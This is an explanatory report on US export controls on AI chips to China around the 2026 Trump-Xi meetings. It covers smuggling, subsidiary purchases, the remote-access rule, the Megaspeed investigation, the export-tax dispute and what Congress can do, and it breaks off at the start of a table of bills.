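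The United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Washington and Moscow still signed several nuclear arms treaties during the Cold War, including one in 1987 that let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. Those treaties limited missiles, but the export controls mostly covered other goods. An agreement to slow AI would be harder to keep separate from export controls, because chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they can't easily see what researchers have learned.

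A pacing agreement would probably need an inventory of China's chips, and export controls have made that harder to compile because Chinese companies have good reason to hide smuggled chips. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the low end, so inspectors would start without a reliable total. A crisis line or a set of shared definitions would not require an inventory, which is one reason to expect talks to produce those first.

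### Trading chips for safety commitments

Washington could instead offer China chips in exchange for inspections or limits on dangerous models. No prominent American politician appears to have proposed this publicly. Before the Busan meeting in October 2025, Senate Democrats rejected using chips as a bargaining tool.

The US could limit the risk by selling the chips in stages. Suppose it offered ten batches of 75,000 B200s and released each one only after inspectors confirmed that Chinese developers were keeping their side of an agreement. Each batch would add about 6% to China's computing power. If China expelled the inspectors after the third batch, it would have gained about 19%. The world's stock of computing power grew by that percentage roughly every two months in 2025. Washington could not take those chips back, but it could withhold the other seven batches. The sales would also create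 a record of who owns the legal chips and where they are.

The signers would have good reasons to object even to this. More chips would speed up the development that the agreement was supposed to slow. Rewarding cooperation with chips might also teach Beijing to withhold it until Washington offered more, even on dangers that threaten China as much as the US. Beijing let in few of the H200s that Washington approved, so it may not want the chips enough to accept inspectors in exchange. Blackwells might tempt it more, since Huawei has nothing comparable yet.

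Chipmaking machines might tempt China even more, because they would reduce its need for American chips. Tokuda's letter apparently did not cover these machines, so Trump could have offered them to Xi without going against the letter. In the long run, they might have helped China more than a shipment of Blackwells.

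## What did Trump and Xi decide about chips?

As far as the public record shows, Trump and Xi decided nothing about AI chips when they met at the White House on September 24, 2026. Neither government announced a concession, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the next day that chips were not really part of the negotiations. Trump could still have promised Xi something in private, but a promise of Blackwell chips looks unlikely because the administration gave no sign of acting on one over the next ten weeks. Tokuda's letter probably had little to do with the outcome.

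### The state visit

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. Trump met his plane at Joint Base Andrews, which no US president had done for a foreign leader in 11 years, according to *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026). They held talks on Thursday before a state dinner. On Friday they had tea at the White House and toured the National Archives.

The main trade result was an extension of the truce in the US-China trade war, which Bessent announced on September 23, before Trump and Xi met. The trade war had at one point pushed tariffs on both sides above 100%. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng moved the truce's end date from November 10 to January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists technology restrictions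 among the questions that the short extension left for the next round of talks, along with tariffs, Chinese purchases and rare earths.

Trump and Xi also launched a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to open a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. They announced no limits on building or using AI. Xi said that AI must stay under human control, while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), the post suggested that he still opposed guardrails. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Greer said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments".

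Trump and Xi left most of the hard subjects unresolved, including trade, AI, Taiwan and China's ties to Iran, according to Holland and Brunnstrom (2026) in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*. Rao (2026), in *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance*, listed results that included more student visas and two pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), said there had been no major breakthroughs but cited experts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

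### What the two governments published

The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the visit, late on September 25. China's state news agency published its own list of eight results the next day. The two accounts differ in places, as the table shows. Its American column draws on press reports of the fact sheet and on Bessent's remarks about the truce.

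| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Agreed recommendations for better treatment of $30 billion of goods in each direction | An "arrangement" for a reciprocal reduction, which officials are to implement |
| Trade truce | Extended by two months | Earlier outcomes extended; no date given |
| AI | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November; incident channel | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November; incident channel |
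| Coal | China to import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and again in 2028 | Not listed |
| Rare earths | Still working on US concerns about shortages | Not listed |
| AI chips and export controls | No item reported | Not listed |

The tariff cuts apply only to what the White House called "non-sensitive" goods. IANS's *Trump, Xi move to ease tariffs on $60 billion trade* (2026) lists farm products, cosmetics, toys and children's car seats as examples, and notes that neither side disclosed the new rates or when they would start. Because negotiators were choosing goods that would cause little trouble, they were unlikely to include Nvidia's best chips.

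Export controls may still be part of the deal through the extension of an earlier agreement. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the leaders endorsed extending what their negotiators had agreed in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, days before the Busan meeting. Those talks prepared the deal in which Washington suspended for a year its rule on companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. If the extension covers that whole package, the rule stays suspended until January instead of returning in November.

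Trump would then have prolonged an old concession on export controls, which the signers had asked him to keep strict. But the suspension makes little difference to sales of Blackwell chips, because a buyer in China needs a licence for those whether or not a blacklisted company owns it. The rule matters more for less restricted goods, which a blacklisted company's subsidiary can often buy freely while the suspension lasts.

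### Whether chips came up

Greer gave the clearest official answer in a CNBC interview on September 25. The Straits Times reported that he called the small quantity of high-quality American chips that need licences "the crown jewels of American technology" and said conversations about them were "not really happening in these negotiations".

That denial is limited, because "these negotiations" most naturally means the trade talks that Bessent and Greer had been running for weeks. Trump could have raised chips with Xi himself. After Greer made a similar denial in May, Trump said that the H200 had come up. In September Greer again spoke on the morning of the last day, probably before the leaders had finished. Trump had also said on Thursday that he and Xi would discuss security, technology and AI, which could include chips.

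This time Trump does not seem to have mentioned chips afterwards. He told reporters that the two countries had made "tremendous strides" but did not elaborate. ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026) concluded that any tangible victories were "so far shrouded in mystery".

There is no public sign that China asked for Blackwell chips or any other specific relief from US chip export controls during the visit. China had criticised the controls for years, and Xi said in Washington that the two countries should shorten their "list of issues", according to IANS. Chinese officials would surely put export controls on such a list, but Xi did not name them.

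China's handling of the H200 is probably a better guide to what it wanted. It keeps out most of the American chips that Washington already lets its companies buy, so it probably had little reason to give something up for permission to buy more. Blackwell chips could be an exception, but China might have cared more about chipmaking machines or keeping its companies off the export blacklists.

Nine days before the state dinner, a source told Reuters that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to attend, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO to attend Trump dinner for Xi, source says* (2026). Stan also expected Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple. The main accounts of the talks do not report that Huang took part in the negotiations, so Trump may have met Elizabeth Warren's demand to keep him out of them. The dinner would still have given Huang a chance to talk to officials from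 both governments on the evening of the summit.

### Could Trump have made a concession in private?

The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence against some concessions than others. If Trump had agreed to let China buy Blackwells generally, BIS would have had to publish a rule raising the ceilings it set in January, and it does not appear to have done so. Its notable chip rule that autumn, published in November, tightened controls on remote access.

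Individual licences are easier to hide because the government does not normally publish them, and officials can approve a sale even under a presumption of denial. The full record of approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 became public only when a House committee released it in November 2026, so a Blackwell licence granted in October 2026 could still be secret. But reporters had identified the main H200 buyers by May, within months of the first approvals, and large shipments would eventually show up in Nvidia's accounts.

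Trump could also have promised to keep delaying the blacklisting of Chinese companies. This is the hardest of the possible private concessions to rule out, because it would require no rule, licence or shipment, and outsiders could not easily tell it apart from ordinary delay.

The rare earths dispute is also evidence against a large secret deal. The most obvious thing for Trump to demand in return for Blackwell chips was steadier shipments of Chinese rare earths. But Fortune reported that the White House was still working after the summit to get those shipments back to "appropriate levels", so he had apparently not secured them.

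Trump approved H200 sales to China less than six weeks after he met Xi in Busan, so a summit that ends without a chip announcement can still be followed by one. He made no comparable announcement in the ten weeks after Xi's visit to Washington.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump travelled to China for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, where he was to meet Xi on November 19. By then, chips were a much bigger political problem for him than they had been in September. Huang had resigned a week earlier. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* described a "widening scandal" over advanced American chips reaching China and a Cabinet divided over how to respond.

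Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the chip licences, joined the trip. Many members of Congress blamed him for weak enforcement. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald had worked with data centre companies in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese clients. Lutnick ran Cantor for decades before handing it to his sons. Trump had the official responsible for licences with him if Xi wanted to discuss them, but Lutnick's presence does not show that they did.

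Four days before the meeting, Bessent said on Fox News that he saw no need for a bipartisan bill on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Bloomberg said Congress might pass within weeks. "We have all the rules we need," he said. "We just need them enforced." He did want more from Nvidia, including a "dramatic shakeup" and answers within ten days about whether it had ignored warning signs that shell companies were sending chips to China.

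Bessent's position partly overlaps with Tokuda's. Keeping and enforcing the existing rules would satisfy her request that Trump maintain strict controls, but without a new law, Trump could still relax those rules on his own. Bessent's call for enforcement was also an awkward defence of the administration's record, because the administration was responsible for enforcing the rules.

Greer said something similar on November 12, the day Huang resigned. He told CNBC that export controls "are important to us", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USTR Greer signals no softening on export controls for chips* (2026). That remark also did not commit the administration to any particular limit.

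The Shenzhen meeting appears to have produced no concession on chips. Ten days later, Trump was still ruling out Blackwell sales for the time being. He and Xi planned to meet once more in 2026, at the December Group of 20 summit in Miami. The trade truce was due to end on January 10, so the subject could easily come up again.

### Did the letter affect the outcome?

Trump announced no new concession on chips in September, which is what the signers had asked for. The letter deserves credit only if he was inclined to make one and the letter helped change his mind, and there is no public evidence of either.

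No official appears to have mentioned the letter. Greer's line about "crown jewels" resembles the letter's argument for keeping the best chips at home, but he was defending a policy older than the letter. Trump had been withholding Blackwell from China since 2025.

The timing was also poor. Tokuda's press release circulated on the day Xi landed and Bessent announced the longer truce. Greer said the trade results took several weeks to negotiate, so the two governments had done much of that work before most people could read her request.

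Republicans were better placed than Democrats to influence Trump. They controlled the committees that could advance a chip bill, and many of them expected Trump to put pressure on Xi, ABC News reported. Moolenaar had urged Trump in a letter to confront Xi over Iran, and David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, said after the talks that Trump had done so. Trump had his own reasons to do that during a war, so this doesn't prove that the letter worked. But Trump would have had to defy his own party as well as the Democrats to give Xi better chips.

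China's priorities may have mattered even more. Trump had no need to resist a request for Blackwells if Xi never made one.

The most convincing explanation for the lack of progress on chips is that the summit was cautious. The two governments agreed on very little that was difficult, and few people had expected them to. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counted technology competition and Taiwan among the many questions that the leaders left unresolved. Caution also explains the lack of progress on Taiwan and rare earths, which a letter about chips cannot.

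None of this proves that the letter had no effect, because even a useful letter would rarely change a result that was already likely. Suppose the letter cut the chance that Trump would offer Xi Blackwells from 10% to 9%. Over 100 such summits, it would prevent one concession on average, and 90 would have ended without a concession anyway, so the result of a single summit can't reveal an effect that small.

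The letter may have had more influence as part of a larger campaign. Schumer, Warren and Moolenaar all warned Trump about technology sales within the same week or two, and together they made it clear that a concession would hurt him politically at home. The White House answered Schumer but promised nothing. The senators' appeal before Busan had also seemed to work until Trump approved sales of the H200.

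## How do Chinese firms get restricted chips without an approved sale?

Chinese companies get restricted chips without an approved sale in three main ways. Smugglers bring chips into China through other countries, subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy them abroad, and data centres outside China rent computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. Smuggling alone has probably supplied several times as much computing power as the licensed H200 sales. To restrict the other two channels, the Commerce Department issued guidance on subsidiaries in May 2026 and a rule on remote access in November. Tokuda's letter was about sales that Trump might approve, and none of these channels depends on his approval.

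### Smuggling through third countries

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025. More recent SemiAnalysis data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If about half of that power goes to the chips themselves, and each draws 700 watts like an H200, that is roughly 1.1 million chips. The two estimates are compatible, especially since the second covers most of another year of smuggling.

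Two Justice Department cases together cover only a small part of the trade that Epoch estimates. At about $35,000 per chip, Epoch's median would be worth about $23 billion. The smuggling network that the department broke up in December 2025 had dealt in at least $160 million worth of chips, or around 4,600 at that price, which is less than 1% of the median. In March 2026 the department charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers.

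Prosecutors usually act after the chips have gone. BIS tried to stop more chips earlier with its November rule, which requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick had determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so the big US cloud companies can keep building there.

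Smugglers could shift to other countries. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list after consulting other officials. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter controls. The US needs their help because its agents have little authority abroad.

Nvidia has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips, and Congress is considering a bill on chip tracking. But Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

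### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also order chips through a subsidiary in another country. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that such a purchase needs a US licence. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the requirement covers chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X and applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is.

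Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap to close. Tech Times describes an 18-month gap, which would have begun around the start of 2025. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to rescind it formally. Morrison Foerster notes that this left it unclear whether parts of the rule that repeated older BIS guidance still applied. The requirement for subsidiaries may have been one of those parts.

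The dispute affects whether Chinese companies that bought Blackwells through subsidiaries in that period did so illegally. If the licence requirement had lapsed, the purchases were legal, and the US government would have a weaker case for making the companies give up the chips.

There is no good public estimate of how many chips Chinese companies have bought through subsidiaries outside China. Officials have said they fear this happened but have not published a proven case. The number could still be large, because a subsidiary can order thousands of chips in an ordinary commercial purchase, and its parent company can use them over the internet without bringing them to China.

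### Remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could not legally buy. BIS advised in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau reasoned that an export meant sending out hardware, software or controlled technology, and that a customer who runs a program on someone else's machine receives none of these. By 2026, a Chinese developer could train an AI model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and download the finished weights.

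The best-known provider is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed could legally rent out chips there, but it would have needed a licence to send them on to China.

SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That is slightly more than Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. The figure is an indirect sign of how big the rental business is, but it does not measure how much computing power Chinese companies were renting at any one time, because cloud contracts often run for several years and some of these may have involved customers outside China.

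### What the November rule changes

BIS announced the remote-access rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a version with industry as early as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that by November 12 the Commerce Department was finalising the rule, which could help the department answer its critics.

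The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely attribute their own rules to others, and Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department over Megaspeed days earlier.

The main provisions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and in Morrison Foerster's analysis, are:

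- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips needs a licence as well.
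- Data centres that already served them above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt.

The threshold is low enough to cover large training runs. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 total about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power without a licence, but these are more useful for running models than for training them. A company can run copies of a finished model in several unconnected data centres, but a large training run needs fast links between all its chips. SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their models overseas.

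The exemption for recommender systems could be important because some of China's biggest AI developers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, also run social media or shopping services. The same chips can recommend videos or train a language model, so American officials would need to know how a data centre is using them. The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but that is easier to check than what those customers use the chips for.

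BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for Blackwell sales to China. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent Blackwells than to buy them. How much the rule reduces remote access will depend on the licences officials grant.

The rule could also change, as BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". The government may struggle to punish data centre companies for rentals before November if they relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice.

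Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 of countermeasures if the US acted unilaterally.

### Megaspeed's purchases and the investigation

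Megaspeed once belonged to 7Road Holdings, a Chinese games company, and a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, used to lead it. A letter from Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced AI chips from Nvidia since June 2024. That is twice Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its third quarter of 2026.

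Other figures are higher. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and a headline in The Information links her to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The figures may cover different things, such as deals agreed rather than chips delivered, or sales through other companies.

US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of its chips to China in violation of export controls. In mid-November the Justice Department still referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) reports that the company's unusual global footprint has raised questions about whether it is a front for the Chinese government. Megaspeed's vacant offices are weak evidence of that, because a cloud company keeps most of its equipment in data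 centres.

The Commerce and Justice departments described the investigation in a joint statement on November 16, which ABC News reported. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

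Press reports describe the handover differently. The New York Times reported on November 9 that the Commerce Department's inquiry had stopped after Nvidia intervened, and Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia had intervened. Warren and Coons asked the administration to preserve correspondence from August 2025 between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and Jeffrey Kessler. They also asked it to preserve records of a reported call from Teter to Kessler about Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive.

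The two accounts are partly compatible, since a transfer to the Justice Department could have ended the Commerce Department's own work. Neither account establishes whether Nvidia's contacts with Kessler influenced the decision. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia would cooperate with any government inquiry, but his prepared statement did not mention those contacts.

Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". If that was the reason, the administration softened its enforcement to protect the trade truce, and Xi gained something from the talks without Trump approving any extra sales.

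### The spying reports and Huang's resignation

On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. They believed she was sending information to Beijing and had developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang, according to ChinaTechNews.com's summary, *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026). The Times also reported that Trump was briefed on the findings and chose not to act. On November 6, it reported that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. The allegations have not been publicly proven.

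Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that his ties to Megaspeed were routine, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026).

| Allegation | Basis | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Suspicion of US authorities; criminal investigation | Jensen Huang: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips" |
| Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset | Press reports citing US officials | Jensen Huang: did not believe she was one while he was in contact with her |
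| She may have passed on information about Nvidia's technology | Press reports | Jensen Huang: never gave her sensitive or confidential information. Nvidia: no reason to believe that its secrets or US security were compromised |
| The Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after Nvidia intervened | Press reports | Commerce and Justice: the Justice Department took over the lead |
| Trump knew of the intelligence and did nothing | Press reports | Trump: first denied being told in May, then said the risks "could have been mentioned" |

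Neither Megaspeed nor the Chinese government appears to have answered the spying reports publicly by early December.

Jensen Huang has admitted much less than the reports allege. Warren and Coons wrote that he had publicly acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and he told the Senate that his affairs had "brought turmoil" to Nvidia. But he denied sharing confidential information. Most of his other denials are about what he believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed diverted chips and Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence.

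Officials reportedly suspected her, but he said the government never gave him a defensive briefing, a warning that a foreign intelligence service might be targeting him. A memorandum about the suspected operation reportedly circulated among senior officials before Trump visited China in May 2026, yet Trump took Jensen Huang with him on Air Force One. Trump later said that any warning "didn't make much of an impact" on him.

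### Inquiries by both parties

In their November 11 letter, Warren and Coons asked the Commerce and State departments and the White House to preserve records on chip exports, Megaspeed and the suspected spying operation, and to confirm by November 17 that they had issued orders to do so.

The next day, the Republican chairmen of three House committees, Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford, asked Huang, Teter and Kessler to appear before Congress. It was their second request to Huang and Nvidia, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). They said the full extent of the national security risk was still unknown and urged Congress to pass four bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

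On November 24, Gregory Meeks and the senior Democrats on three other House committees asked when Trump had first learned of the relationship, who had told him, and what he had done about it. They also asked for his administration's communications with Nvidia's board between the resignation and the reinstatement, and noted that Huang apparently still sat on the president's council of science advisers.

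The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on December 3. He said that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. A Wall Street analyst predicted afterwards that Nvidia would face harsher criticism, according to CBS News' *Nvidia faces even more heat after Jensen Huang's rocky Senate hearing* (2026).

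According to ABC News, Singapore's government confirmed that it had also investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's findings could matter as much as anything Congress learns, because Singapore and Malaysia can inspect the sites and shipping records directly.

### What refusing a sale achieves

The signers objected to loopholes in the controls, but they asked Trump to turn down sales. The effect of a refusal depends on how many more chips Chinese companies would smuggle, buy abroad or rent than if the sales had been approved.

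Suppose Trump refuses to sell China 750,000 B200s, which are equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. With China's existing stock at 2.7 million H100-equivalents, the result would be:

| Share of the refused chips replaced through other channels | Computing power still withheld (H100-equivalents) | As a share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 million | 63% |
| A quarter | 1.3 million | 47% |
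| Half | 0.85 million | 32% |
| Three quarters | 0.43 million | 16% |

Smugglers would find it hard to replace half of the refused chips, because they would have to bring in another 850,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate for everything they had smuggled through 2025. A refusal would therefore keep out most of the computing power if smuggling were the only alternative.

Renting was a much bigger weakness in the export controls when the signers wrote to Trump in September. A data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese owner could buy Blackwells without a US licence and rent them to Chinese companies. With enough money and electricity, such rentals could in principle have replaced a large part of any sale that Trump refused.

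Even then, a refusal would have affected who controlled the chips. Washington cannot take back chips it has let China import, but it can cut off access to rented ones, as it began to do in November. Chinese companies that depend on foreign data centres also risk losing access mid-project.

Approving a sale would reduce demand for smuggled and rented chips, but only because Chinese companies could then buy the same chips legally. If Trump keeps refusing, how much computing power they can rent instead will depend on the remote-access licences that BIS grants before the February deadline.

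## Can Congress stop a president from easing chip controls?

Congress can stop a president from easing chip controls, but only by passing a law. A letter from 15 members has no legal force. The laws in force in early December 2026 left nearly every decision about chip exports to the executive branch, and courts seldom review those decisions. On December 8, House Republicans published a final text of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, but neither chamber had yet voted on it.

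### What members can do without a law

A president does not have to follow or even answer a letter from members of Congress. Tokuda and her 14 colleagues made up about 3% of the House. They belonged to the minority party, so they could not schedule a vote on a bill, and could force one only if 218 members signed a petition.

Some members have a legal right to information. Any seven members of the House Oversight Committee can request records from an agency, although administrations of both parties have fought such requests in court. Under ECRA, licence applications are confidential, but officials must hand them over if the chairman or senior minority member of a committee that oversees export controls asks, and the full committee can decide to publish them.

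In November, Brian Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee released the six-month-old records of approved chip sales that Inquisitr reported on. Publishing them embarrassed the administration but could not cancel a licence.

### What ECRA requires of the president

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, so a president's control over exports comes mostly from laws Congress has passed. ECRA grants that control broadly, without naming any chip, setting a performance limit or forbidding sales to China. The presumption of denial that keeps Blackwell out of China is in BIS's own regulations, which it can rewrite.

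The president and his officials do have some duties:

- **Policy aims.** They must follow ECRA's statement of policy, but it is broad enough to support either approving or refusing a chip sale.
- **Defence industry.** They must refuse a licence if the export would do significant harm to the industries that supply the US military. This is the closest ECRA comes to forbidding a sale, but officials decide for themselves whether the harm is significant.
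- **Agency review.** Under an executive order from 1995, the State, Defense and Energy departments can review applications. A department that objects can appeal through a series of committees and finally to the president. That is a weak check on a sale the president has already announced, as Trump had with the H200.
- **Notice and reports.** The president must tell two congressional committees about changes to the export rules in advance, explain the reasons, and report to Congress every year. The committees cannot block a change.

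ECRA is stricter about countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism, which do not include China. Officials must notify Congress 30 days before they license a controlled export to one of these countries.

A president can use the same freedom to tighten controls, as the Trump administration did with its November rule on remote access. A later administration could loosen that rule just as quickly.

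### Why courts rarely intervene

People who think a federal agency has acted unreasonably can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts export control decisions from that law's provisions on court review. Judges can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond their powers under ECRA, but they will not consider whether approving a particular sale was wise.

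Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tested this in court after BIS put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that ECRA did not allow blacklisting for human rights reasons. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington found that the company was unlikely to win, because ordinary judicial review was unavailable and BIS had not clearly broken the statute.

Someone suing to stop a chip sale would have an even harder case than Changji Esquel, which had at least lost business. A plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, and it is not obvious who suffers one when Nvidia sells a chip to Alibaba. An American company still waiting for its own chips might qualify. Members of Congress probably would not, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Raines v. Byrd* in 1997 that six members could not sue merely because a law had weakened Congress's power.

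### Is the 25% charge an export tax?

The government's 25% charge on H200 sales is easier to challenge, because the objection to it is constitutional. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, set out how it works in a November 12 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026):

1. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan and sends them to the United States for a security review.
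2. When they enter, the government collects a 25% tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a power over imports that threaten national security.
3. The Commerce Department licenses the chips for export, and Nvidia sends them on to China.

The tariff comes to $8,750 on a chip priced at about $35,000. It would be $600 million on the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter, or somewhat less if customs officials value the chips below their sale price.

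Wyden and Neal call this an unconstitutional export tax that the administration has tried to disguise as a security tariff. Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Southern delegates insisted on this clause in 1787 because their states depended on exporting crops. Congress cannot tax exports, so it cannot authorize the president to tax them.

The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match their use of it. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports, set at 0.125% of the cargo's value, because a cargo's value is not a reliable measure of how much an exporter uses a port. A 25% charge would be much harder to defend as a fee for testing chips.

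The administration's formal defence is that the charge is a tariff on imports. Trump imposed it by proclamation in January 2026, on the finding that semiconductor imports threatened national security. Courts have usually given presidents wide discretion under Section 232. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let President Gerald Ford use it to charge fees on imported oil. Government lawyers could also argue that a chip made in Taiwan and only tested in the United States is not exported "from any State".

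The case probably depends on whether the chips are taxed because they are being exported. A general tax is lawful even if some of the taxed goods are later exported. But the proclamation exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be exported. Those chips enter the country because BIS requires an American laboratory to test them. The timing also weakens the administration's case. Trump announced the government's 25% share on December 8, 2025, but the Commerce Department says it did not send him its report on the threat from imports until December 22.

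Wyden and Neal seem to have the better argument, because a tariff that applies only to chips that pass through the United States is hard to explain as protection against imports. Gregory Meeks made the same objection more bluntly, saying "They were trying to do something illegal" (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). ECRA also forbids fees for licence applications, and collecting the money as a tariff gets around that ban.

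The charge may never reach a court. Nvidia and AMD pay it, so they have the clearest right to sue, but they might lose their licences if they did. Wyden and Neal asked Lutnick only to preserve records, as the first step in an investigation. They also wanted to know whether politics had influenced the H200 decision, because Huang and Nvidia had directed at least $26 million to Trump's priorities, including a new White House ballroom.

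A court ruling against the tariff would not stop the sales. Nvidia would get its money back, and its export licences would remain valid. Trump would have one less reason to approve sales but could still approve them.

### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed laws that would limit this power or make the existing controls harder to evade.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Would it have barred Blackwell sales? |
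|---|---|---|---|---|
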